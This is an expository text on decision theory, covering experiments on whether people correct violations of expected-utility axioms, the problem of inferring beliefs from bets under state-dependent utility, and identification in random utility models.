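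It's hard to imagine a taste that would make the worse lottery attractive. More likely, many of the 27 didn't follow the explanation or didn't think a few cents were worth the effort. Subjects also showed signs of fatigue. They left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at the last, although this difference could be chance. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent, which is too much to be chance.

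### Which violations people correct

When subjects' choices violated a control rule they had selected, they also changed those choices to fit the rule 20 percent of the time, so some of the 47 percent for the real axioms may just reflect a willingness to follow any rule on the screen. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, made this comparison separately for each axiom, after averaging each person's violations so that people with many of them didn't dominate the result. They found that people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, IIA and transitivity.

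They conclude that people don't see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but the evidence for this is uneven. Subjects changed their choices in 79 percent of violations of consistency, about as often as for IIA. There were only seven violations of the control rule, too few for a meaningful comparison, as Bayle and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is much stronger for independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 percent of violations of independence and the same percentage of violations of its opposite.

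The positive result for transitivity is also weaker than it looks. Of the 41 violations, 32 came from a list of choices between one risky lottery and sure amounts from $14 to $16.50. A person violated transitivity by, for example, choosing $14.50 over the lottery but the lottery over $15. This looks like a slip, and subjects corrected it in 22 of the 32 cases. But Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked anyone to reconcile this list with the control rule, because they couldn't explain how to make the list fully intransitive. The comparison is therefore between corrections of an obvious slip and responses to quite different questions.

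Bayle and colleagues tested IIA in a new online experiment with 451 people. On average, participants changed 21 percent of their violations to fit IIA, compared with 7 percent for its opposite. This confirms the effect, but it was larger in the original laboratory experiment, where the figures were 71 and 17 percent. Online, 78 percent of participants selected IIA, but 51 percent selected its opposite, a rule that gives people an option they have just passed over. Selecting a rule online may therefore be weak evidence that someone endorses it.

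Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity partly explains why people corrected some violations and not others. People most often left violations of dominance, independence and branch independence uncorrected, and these axioms all involve mixtures of lotteries. Someone who finds it hard to see how an axiom applies to a choice will also find it hard to see that the choice violates it, even with the axiom on the screen. This explanation is plausible, but Bayle and colleagues caution that the lotteries also differed in other ways. In two of the transitivity questions, for example, one option was clearly the best.

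They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting the axiom. This is a rival explanation, since people must understand an axiom to reject it on reflection. If most people were rejecting independence, we would expect them to drop the rule when they saw that their choices conflicted with it. People dropped the rule in only 16 percent of violations in the laboratory and 24 percent online, and far more often kept both the rule and the choices.

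Still, some people seem to reject independence knowingly. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test that rewards stopping to check an intuitive answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. If people failed to correct their choices only because the axiom was too complex, the higher scorers should have sided with it more often than the lower scorers.

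### Whether most violations are mistakes

Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment because they suspected that it favoured the axioms. Next to an absurd opposite, almost any axiom looks sensible, and nothing in the original displays suggested a reason to break one. They therefore left out the control rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and used lotteries in which a person might violate an axiom to avoid regret. One of their dominance questions offered these two lotteries:

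| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the dominance axiom, because it has the same chance of €30 and a higher chance of €9 (42 percent rather than 38). But someone who picks it gets nothing in the last column, where the second lottery pays €30.

With these changes, the 237 subjects in the main experiment selected the axioms only 61 percent of the time on average, ranging from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence. In the final stage, everyone could revise everything, even if they had not selected an axiom or had not violated it. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and satisfying it, and intentional if they end up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. A quarter of all person-axiom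 pairs fell into one of these two groups, and about 70 percent of those were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

This seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, but much of the difference comes from which participants the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected the axiom, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. It fell from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 percent for dominance.

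Herweg and colleagues' classification has its own bias, towards treating violations as intentional. When someone violates an axiom and then changes nothing, the violation counts as intentional if they had declined the axiom, but goes into a residual category if they had selected it. Doing nothing can therefore count as evidence of intent but never of a mistake, even though a tired or confused subject will also do nothing. Declining an axiom is also weak evidence that someone rejects it, since some people just like to choose for themselves.

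Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about fatigue by pointing out that people changed their minds about the axiom in the final stage in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. Those people clearly made an active change. But in the other 71 percent of intentional cases, people kept their original view of the axiom, so the overall figure of 70 percent probably overstates how many violations people would defend.

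How the experimenters display the lotteries also affects how often people violate dominance. In the main experiment, 52 percent of the subjects did so at least once. Another 112 people saw only each lottery's prizes and their probabilities, listed from smallest prize to largest, and none of them violated dominance. The linked display may have given people a reason to choose the worse lottery or hidden that it was worse.

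### Does reconsidering uncover a preference or create one?

People who change their choices to fit an axiom may not have been committed to it beforehand. They may have formed the commitment during the experiment, or may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Benjamin and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they brought many of their subjects back.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several ways. For instance, a student might choose between two lotteries that unfold in two stages, and later between one-stage lotteries with the same final probabilities. Expected utility theory requires the same choice both times. The researchers broke the independence axiom down into six simple requirements of this kind, so that students could see the point of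 each without an explanation. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed the student the two problems together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. Among them, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 percent at the start of the first session to 8.4 percent at the end of the second, and the share of possible intransitivities fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. These students accepted most of the parts of independence much more readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted the whole axiom, which fits the view that complexity keeps people from correcting violations.

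The students may also have felt more pressure to be consistent. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed. The students revised only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs, so they weren't changing their answers just because someone asked. But the check doesn't show how they would react to hearing that they had contradicted themselves. For the inconsistent pairs, the students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that this wording hints at an error.

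Despite the pressure, the inconsistency rate for one requirement didn't fall. It was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. The requirement was that a later choice shouldn't depend on whether the person has already turned down a safe alternative. So the students didn't accept every requirement in the procedure, and some may care about what they have given up.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students why they had changed their choices. In 45.7 percent of cases, students answered "I made a mistake when I first chose", as one would expect if reconsidering had uncovered an existing preference. In another 38.4 percent, they answered "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take both answers as support for the axiom, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, the second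 answer describes a new preference. If a student's original choice violated the axiom but matched their old preference, it wasn't a mistake about what they wanted at the time.

The second session offers a test that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. If reconsidering uncovers preferences a student already had, the student's final choices in the two sessions should agree more than the initial ones did. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1 percent for initial choices to 72.2 percent for final ones. Most students faced different amounts of money the second time, which could hide some agreement, but among those who faced the same amounts it still rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 percent.

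Reconsideration therefore removed nearly two thirds of the inconsistencies but at most about a fifth of the disagreements between sessions. Some students probably recovered a stable preference, but many others seem to have settled on consistent answers that would have been different on another day. These students may well be committed to being consistent without having a fixed preference.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's reasoning as a way of correcting one's own choices, but argue that it doesn't support the claim that behavioural economists can identify people's hidden preferences.

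### Accepting an axiom and choosing by it

If people used the axioms they accept when they choose, they should violate those axioms less often than other people do. Four comparisons show no such difference:

| Experiment | Axioms | Violation rate, people who selected the axiom | Violation rate, people who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | All six | 30% | 24% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online | Independence | 42% | 39% |
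| Bayle and colleagues, online | IIA | 18% | 19% |
| Herweg and colleagues, laboratory | Four of the six, with a different version of consistency | 41% | 39% |

The rates for Herweg and colleagues count anyone who violated an axiom at least once, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, but the comparison within each row is fair. Knowing that someone accepts an axiom doesn't help predict whether their choices will satisfy it, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they were applying the axiom when they chose.

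However, some people who didn't select an axiom may still agree with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with an axiom and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice. If many of the people who declined an axiom were like this, the table would hide a difference between those who accept it and those who reject it. The experimenters also picked questions that tend to produce violations, so an axiom that people apply to easy choices could fail to influence them on these questions.

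People may also use an axiom to check a choice they have already made. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices where they had broken the axiom were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed all of them to follow it. The participant applied the axiom to these choices only when revising them.

Benjamin and colleagues found that the effect of such checking can carry over to new choices. Students had fewer inconsistencies at the start of the second session than at the start of the first, even when the amounts of money were different, so they can't simply have remembered their answers. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to try harder to be consistent. If so, an observer who finds that these students' later choices satisfy the axioms is partly observing an effect of the first experiment.

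## Bets: separating what an agent believes from what it values

In Allais's problem, the experimenter tells people the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge the probabilities themselves. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may think rain unlikely, or may have little use for the prize if it rains. An observer has to infer both the agent's beliefs and its values from the same choices.

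In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to do this. It starts with an event E such that, for any prizes x and y, the agent doesn't care whether it gets x if E happens and y otherwise, or the other way round. The observer gives E a probability of one half and uses it to measure everything else:

1. Suppose the agent finds a bet that pays a if E happens and d otherwise as good as one that pays b if E happens and c otherwise. Then u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), so a exceeds b in utility by as much as c exceeds d. Comparisons like this build up a utility scale.
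2. For any other event F, suppose the agent finds b for sure as good as a bet that pays a if F happens and c otherwise. The probability of F is then [u(b) − u(c)] / [u(a) − u(c)].

Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954. He described an option as an *act*, which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Apart from a technical condition for acts with infinitely many consequences, he assumed that:

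- the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all acts, and isn't indifferent between all of them;
- if two acts have the same consequences in some states, changing those shared consequences doesn't affect which act the agent prefers (this is the version of independence that Savage himself violated);
- replacing a consequence with a better one improves an act, unless the agent treats the states in question as impossible;
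- which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize;
- one can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's consequence in any one of them doesn't reverse a given strict preference.

Savage proved that such an agent can be described as maximising expected utility. The probabilities in this description are unique, and the utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit. An observer therefore seems able to infer the agent's exact degrees of belief from its choices.

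The ranking has to cover a great many acts, including *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. A constant act is easy to imagine if the consequence is a sum of money, but if the consequence is walking home dry without an umbrella, the act has to bring that about even in a downpour. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, points out that the requirement becomes less plausible as the consequences describe in more detail what the agent cares about. But the uniqueness claim has a problem even when the consequences are sums of money.

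### When money matters more in the rain

Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning 1 unit of money if it rains and winning 1 unit if it stays dry. It may believe rain has a probability of 1/2 and value money equally in either case. Or it may believe rain has a probability of only 1/3 but value money twice as much when it rains, perhaps because it will need a taxi. The two bets would still be equally good, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

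A bet that pays a if it rains and b if it stays dry has value ½u(a) + ½u(b) on the first description and ⅔u(a) + ⅔u(b) on the second. The second value is always 4/3 of the first, so both descriptions rank all bets in the same order.

The same method works for any number of states. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and uₛ the utility function in that state. Pick a positive factor kₛ for each state, multiply the state's utility by it, divide the state's probability by it, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

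vₛ(x) = kₛuₛ(x) and q(s) = p(s) / (kₛZ), where Z is the sum of p(t)/kₜ over all states t.

The expected value of any act under q and v is its expected value under p and u, divided by Z. Since Z is the same for every act, no choice between acts can distinguish the two descriptions. An observer can attribute to the agent any beliefs q that give every state a positive probability, by setting kₛ = p(s)/q(s). The agent might think that rain has a probability of 1 percent, as long as money is worth 99 times as much to it in the rain as when it is dry.

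*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that this is true even of an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms. The agent's probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Ramsey's method needs the same assumption. He required that the agent not care whether E itself happens, but the rain example shows that an agent can be willing to swap the prizes and still care.

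Savage's axioms do rule out some ways in which utility can depend on the state. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of the case. In one, the man thinks success and failure are equally likely. His utility for an amount x is x if his wife lives, but √x if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her.

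He can now bet either on the operation failing or on an event that has a 10 percent probability and can happen only if the operation succeeds. For a prize of 100, the expected utilities are 5 for failure and 10 for the other event, so he bets on the other event. For a prize of 9, they are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on failure. This violates the assumption that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event he bets on. In another version, he would become an ascetic and prefer less money to more, which violates the assumption that better consequences improve an act.

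An observer can detect both reactions from his bets. But if his wife's death would halve the utility of every sum, he satisfies all the axioms, and an observer who applies Savage's theorem will conclude that he gives her death a probability of 1/3. Baccelli imagines a more extreme case, in which a political expert expects a certain candidate to win but thinks this would be so disastrous that money would mean nothing to her afterwards. Since she won't give up anything to win a bet on this candidate, she seems to think that the candidate can't win.

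*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she values money equally whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she gives continued paralysis a probability of 10 percent. If money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers and can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies 25 percent.

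Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### What else the observer could find out

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze suggested observing agents that can influence the state. Suppose an agent can take a free precaution that reduces the probability of a fire from 1/2 to 1/4. It will take the precaution if it has bet against a fire, but not if it has bet on one. It is therefore indifferent between winning 1 unit if there is a fire and winning 2/3 of a unit if there isn't, because the expected values, 1/2 × 1 and 3/4 × 2/3, are equal.

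Now suppose an observer doubles the utility of money in a fire and adjusts the probabilities as before. Z is 3/4 without the precaution and 7/8 with it, so the two bets are now worth 2/3 and 4/7. Under this description the agent would prefer the first bet, so its indifference rules the description out. Baccelli shows that the beliefs are unique if the agent can bring about as many different probability distributions as there are states, with none of them a weighted combination of the others.

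This works only if influencing the state doesn't reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it by the same amount whatever the agent does, and if the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on which act the agent chose. Baccelli (2019) also analyses such agents and concludes that influence is generally not enough to identify beliefs. Tsakas adds that nobody can influence a state that is already settled, such as whether it rained yesterday.

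The choices also don't show that the agent has any influence. An optimist who can't affect the fire, but evaluates each bet using whichever of the two probabilities is more favourable, would make the same choices. Baccelli uses this similarity to argue that the problem is less severe outside expected utility theory. If an agent has a rich enough set of possible probabilities and judges each act by the least favourable of them, an observer can identify the set even if the agent can't influence anything. But this still assumes that utility doesn't vary with the act, and the set may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs.

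In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking agents to choose under hypothetical probabilities. In the rain example, the observer would ask the agent to suppose that rain has a probability of 1/2 and then choose again. The agent is still indifferent if it values money equally in both kinds of weather, but it now prefers the bet on rain if it values money twice as much in the rain.

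The agent has to set aside its beliefs for this question while keeping its values, and the observer can't check this by making the chance of rain 50 percent. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) shows that the 1983 system doesn't guarantee unique beliefs, because it relies on one arbitrarily chosen hypothetical probability. An earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee unique beliefs. The beliefs that the earlier system yields may differ from the standard ones even when preferences are state-independent, just as 1/3 differs from 1/2 in the rain example. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, as these hypothetical ones do.

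Karni later developed a method that relies on choices alone. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the agent decides in advance which action to take and which bet to hold after each possible observation. The observer looks for "constant utility bets", which leave the agent equally well off however things turn out. The observer can recognise these bets from a distinctive pattern in the agent's choices, and so doesn't have to assume that a given sum of money is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. The method needs much richer data than ordinary bets provide.

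Tsakas uses ordinary bets, but on a different event from the one the agent cares about. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. If she cares only about whether he recovers, then when he does recover, money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo. So an observer can offer her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers, and separate bets that count only if he doesn't.

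Suppose these bets show that her probability that he got the drug is ¾ if he recovers and ⅓ if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, then her overall probability that he got the drug is ¾r + ⅓(1 − r). This must equal ½, so r is 0.4. Her probability that he recovers if he got the placebo is then ¼ × 0.4 / ½, or 0.2. She would also give his recovery this probability if there were no trial.

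The method fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because both conditional probabilities are then 1/2 and the equation holds for every r. It also fails if she cares about the drug for some other reason, such as its side effects. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with a more plausible one about a variable they choose. Tsakas's method seems the most practical of the remedies, since an observer who doubts one proxy can try another.

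### Beliefs that aren't probabilities

All these remedies assume that the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities and that it weights utilities by them. Zynda's alternative to expected utility theory drops both assumptions. Take an agent that maximises expected utility with probabilities p, and replace each probability with

c(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

The new degrees of belief, c, run from 1 to 10. If p gives rain a probability of 1/2, then c gives rain 5.5 and dry weather 5.5. These add up to 11, but the degree of belief that one or the other will happen is only 10. So c isn't a probability function, even on a different scale.

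To compensate, the agent evaluates an act by a different rule. For each event, it multiplies the consequence's utility by its degree of belief in the event, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

the sum of [c(E)u(E) − u(E)] = 9 × the sum of p(E)u(E),

where u(E) is the utility of what the act yields if E happens. Every act is worth nine times its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

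The probability weighting that can explain Allais's problem can hide an agent's beliefs in a similar way. An agent's degree of belief in every event might be √p, where p is the probability a better-informed agent would assign, so that it is 50 percent confident when the better-informed agent would say 25 percent. If it also squares its degrees of belief when it weights prizes by rank, the two distortions cancel, and an observer would see a perfect expected-utility maximiser with sensible probabilities.

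*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for whether two theories describe different minds or the same mind in different notation. They differ only in notation if one can translate the beliefs and the utilities separately, number by number, and still match every possible agent in one theory with an agent in the other that has the same preferences. Zynda's description passes. The one with squared degrees of belief fails, because that agent has a real attitude to risk that the ordinary agent lacks. The rain example also fails, because the factor applied to each utility depends on the agent's beliefs, so one can't translate the utilities on their own. Someone who thinks probabilities are only a way of summarising preferences would count all of these as the same description.

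Zynda considered treating as real only the features that all the alternative descriptions share, and concluded that this would reduce degrees of belief to an ordering of events by how likely the agent finds them. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that an ordering can't express that someone finds one thing *much* more likely than another. Such differences help explain behaviour, including how long people deliberate before staking a prize on one proposition instead of another. If the alternatives include descriptions with state-dependent utility, they don't share even this ordering, since rain can be as likely as dry weather on one description and half as likely on another.

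### What a representation theorem can support

Meacham and Weisberg mainly argue against the claim that the probabilities and utilities in a representation theorem are the agent's actual beliefs and desires. They argue that this claim is either a hypothesis about psychology or a definition, and that it fails in either case.

As a hypothesis about people in general, the theorem conflicts with the evidence, because people violate the axioms in cases like Allais's. Other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as cumulative prospect theory, fit people's choices better, which weakens the claim that the theorem is approximately true of them. Meacham and Weisberg also object to the conditional claim that the theorem would correctly describe people's minds if they satisfied the axioms. They reply that there is no evidence about such people, and that such people could have come to satisfy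 the axioms in many different ways.

We can avoid these problems by defining "belief" and "desire" as whatever the theorem yields, but then we have no reason to think the words have their usual meanings. Anyone who has beliefs and desires in this sense also maximises expected utility automatically, so it is pointless to say that people *should* maximise it.

The argument also affects attempts to prove that rational people have probabilistic beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg describe a man who wants above all to drink the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that his choices look like those of some expected-utility maximiser, he is rational, because a puritan who maximised expected utility could make the same choices.

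David Christensen tried to fill the gap with another rule, that someone who is more confident of one event than of another should prefer to stake a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg show that this isn't enough. If we replace every probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, and certainty with infinity, the events stay in the same order, so the agent still obeys Christensen's rule even though an impossible event now has a degree of belief of −1.

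These objections show that we can't *deduce* beliefs from preferences alone, but bets can still be evidence about beliefs when the observer has other information. If we know that a stranger has no stake in tomorrow's weather, we can learn a good deal about what they expect from their willingness to bet on rain.

### Simplicity and charity

Which description of an agent's choices is simplest depends on how the observer describes the prizes. A single utility function is simpler than a different one for each state, so choosing the simplest description that fits seems to favour Savage's probabilities. Baccelli illustrates the dependence on how prizes are described with a two-currency example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane.

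Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if candidate A wins an election and two dollars if candidate B wins. An agent gives each candidate a probability of 1/2 and wants as many dollars as possible on average. It is indifferent between a dollar if A wins and a dollar if B wins, so an observer who measures value in dollars infers a probability of 1/2 for A. But the agent is also indifferent between two euros if A wins and one euro if B wins, so an observer who measures value in euros infers a probability of 1/3. Each observer uses a single utility function, and the agent satisfies the axioms in both currencies. Simplicity is not a reliable guide to an agent's goals either. To choose between the two probabilities, we need to know which currency has a constant value to the agent, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

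The philosopher David Lewis thought that an interpreter could never work out a person's beliefs and desires from choices alone, and must also prefer some kinds of mind to others. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about the person, including how they would behave after any possible course of experience. Elliott reconstructs Lewis's argument that even these facts aren't enough.

Suppose three possible worlds differ only in ways that never affect what the person experiences or does. Two interpretations assign them these probabilities and values:

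| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Total probability | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.1, value 3 | 0.2, value 6 | 0.3, value 9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Second interpretation | 0.3, value 7 | 0.3, value 7 | 0, value 5 | 0.6 | 7 |

No experience or action distinguishes these worlds, so only their total probability and average value affect the person's choices. The interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour whatever the person later experiences. But under the first, the person considers World 3 the most likely and the best of the three, while under the second, they are certain that it isn't actual.

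Lewis's solution was a principle of charity, which favours beliefs and desires that are "reasonable for one who has lived the life that he has lived". He also held that some properties are more natural than others, so an interpreter should normally take people to have beliefs about green things rather than things that are green until some arbitrary date. Elliott notes that Lewis said little about what these constraints are and gave little argument that they would rule out enough interpretations.

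Representation theorems derive unique beliefs from preferences, which seems to conflict with Lewis's argument. Elliott replies that the theorems need information that even Lewis's interpreter doesn't have. To learn how someone ranks their 83rd- and 84th-best options, an observer would have to know what they would choose if nothing else were available. But a person who discovered that they had only those two options would have to revise many of their beliefs. Their choice would reflect the revised beliefs, which may be very different from their current ones. The inference is much safer for small restrictions, such as a restaurant running out of one dish.

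Charity can sometimes decide between interpretations that fit an agent's bets equally well. Suppose doctors have told the paralysed man's wife that one patient in four never recovers. It would be reasonable for her to believe them, and to value money more if he recovers. A charitable interpreter will therefore conclude that she thinks there is a 25 percent chance he will stay paralysed, and that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. But she would make the same decision about the insurance if she distrusted the doctors, put the chance at 10 percent and valued money equally either way. Since the interpreter assumed that her beliefs were reasonable, the interpretation isn't evidence that they are.

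## Choices that vary: several rankings or one ranking with noise

Agents often choose differently when they face the same options again, but the methods for interpreting bets assume that they don't. A commuter who takes the bus on 60 percent of mornings may have one ranking and sometimes depart from it, or may have a ranking that changes from day to day. If the observer knows only that 60 percent of a city's commuters take the bus, it is also possible that every commuter has a fixed ranking but their rankings differ.

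The *random utility model*, which H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced around 1960, covers all three cases. It is a probability distribution over rankings. For each choice, one ranking is drawn at random from this distribution, and the agent takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. So the probability of picking x from menu A, written P(x, A), is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in A. An observer usually has to estimate these probabilities from frequencies, but can often read them directly from a language model.

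One ranking with noise can produce the same choices as several exact rankings. Suppose each option has a fixed utility, and on each occasion a random error raises or lowers it. Each set of errors puts the options in some order, so the noise amounts to a distribution over rankings. Logit choice is the special case in which the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. Choice frequencies alone can therefore show at most how likely each ranking is, not whether the agent has one noisy ranking or several exact ones.

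### Luce's axiom and the two buses

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a counterpart of IIA for choice probabilities. *Luce's axiom* requires the ratio between the probabilities of picking x and y to be the same on every menu that contains both. If no probability is zero, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight w(x) such that

P(x, A) = w(x) / the sum of w(y) over every y in A.

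Setting w(x) = exp(u(x)/s) gives the logit formula. The weights are unique once the observer scales them to add up to 1, as Chambers and Turansick note in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*. But the weights determine only the differences in utility divided by the noise scale, so an agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise looks just like one with weak preferences and little noise.

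Gérard Debreu raised a famous objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, travellers choose between a car and a blue bus. Suppose half of them take the car. Then a red bus arrives that is identical to the blue one except for its colour. Half the travellers still take the car, but the rest now split evenly between the two buses, so each bus gets a quarter of the travellers. The ratio of car travellers to blue bus travellers rises from 1 to 2, which violates the axiom.

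If each of the three possible pairs splits evenly, only one distribution over rankings fits. Half the travellers put the car first, half put it last, and each half is evenly divided over the two buses. So anyone who prefers one bus to the car also prefers the other bus to the car. This rules out logit noise, where the errors are independent, but not noise in general, because an error that affects both buses equally could produce the same choices.

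Every ranking in the mix satisfies IIA, so the violation doesn't show that any traveller is inconsistent. It also doesn't show whether travellers differ from one another or each varies from day to day. They may not care about the colour, and just board whichever bus comes first.

### What the Block–Marschak conditions test

The *Block–Marschak conditions* test whether any distribution over rankings fits the choice probabilities. The simplest condition is that adding an option never makes the agent more likely to pick one of the others. *Axiomatization of random utility models with missing data* (2023) sets out the general form, which for a menu A and an option x in A requires that

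P(x, A) − (the sum of P(x, B) over all menus B that add one option to A) + (the same sum for menus that add two options) − … ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts every option outside A above x, and x above everything else in A. Since a probability can't be negative, the conditions are necessary. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient.

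For example, suppose an agent picks x 80 percent of the time from {x, y}, 80 percent from {x, z} and 50 percent from {x, y, z}. Adding an option always makes x less likely, so x passes the simplest condition. If the agent draws a ranking at random for each choice, y beats x in 20 percent of draws and z beats x in 20 percent, so x loses to at least one of them in at most 40 percent. The agent should therefore pick x from all three at least 60 percent of the time. The condition for the menu {x} fails because 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1, which is negative.

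If the choice probabilities fail the test, no single distribution over rankings can account for the choices from every menu. The attraction effect violates even the simplest condition, that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, because adding the decoy makes a competing option more popular.

Choices can pass this test even if nobody has a ranking. Suppose half of a population always picks a over b, b over c and c over a, the other half always makes the opposite choices, and everyone picks with equal probability when offered all three. Across the population, each option is then chosen equally often from every pair and from the triple. These probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom, and an equal mix of the six possible rankings fits them perfectly, although nobody's choices from pairs are transitive. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023)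 studies more generally when a transitive model can fit choices that come from nontransitive preferences.

Transitive people can also look intransitive as a group. If a third of them rank the options abc (a first, c last), a third bca and a third cab, then two thirds pick a over b, two thirds pick b over c, and two thirds pick c over a.

### Two populations with the same choices

When there are three options or fewer, at most one distribution over rankings fits the choice probabilities. This is no longer true with four, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 with two populations. In the first, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In the second, half have abdc and half have bacd. Here is what each of them picks from the 11 menus with at least two options:

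| Menus | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d} | a | b | a | b |
| {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} | a | a | a | a |
| {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, c, d} | b | b | b | b |
| {c, d} | c | d | d | c |

In both populations, a and b each get half the choices whenever both are available, and c and d each get half when they are the only two options. Choices from the other six menus are unanimous. An observer with unlimited data from every menu couldn't tell the populations apart, even though they have no ranking in common.

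Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. No menu reveals this difference, because the ranking of c and d affects the choice only when a and b are both missing. The two populations are the extremes of a range. If a share θ of the people have each of the rankings abcd and badc, and a share ½ − θ have each of the other two, the choice probabilities are the same for every θ from 0 to ½.

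This doesn't affect sales predictions for any of the 11 menus, but it can matter for other decisions. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, present the example using an apple, a banana, cherries and a dragonfruit. Suppose a canteen stops selling single fruits and offers two boxes instead, one with an apple and cherries, the other with a banana and a dragonfruit. Everyone in the first population can get a box with both the fruit they prefer between apple and banana and the one they prefer between cherries and dragonfruit, but nobody in the second population can.

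If the rankings belong to different people, an observer can tell the populations apart by following individuals. In the first population, someone who picks a over b will later pick c over d. But if one person makes all the choices and draws a new ranking each time, following that person doesn't help, because each choice comes from a separate draw.

The problem also arises beyond this example. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, proves that a mix of rankings is the only one that produces its choice probabilities unless it contains two rankings that have the same set of options at the top but order both that set and the remaining options differently. Swapping the bottom parts of two such rankings gives a new mix with the same choice probabilities. Caradonna and Turansick prove that a series of these swaps can turn any mix into any other with the same choice probabilities.

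When a mix gives every ranking of four or more options some probability, other mixes produce the same choice probabilities. Logit noise gives every ranking some probability, so infinitely many mixes fit even choices that exactly satisfy Luce's axiom. The logit model has unique weights only because it assumes a particular form of noise.

### Restrictions that make the mix unique

An observer can make the mix of rankings unique by ruling out some rankings in advance. There are n! possible rankings of n options, and Chambers and Turansick show that a list of permitted rankings can guarantee a unique mix only if it contains at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 of them.

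| Options | Possible rankings | Most that a list can permit | Most under single crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

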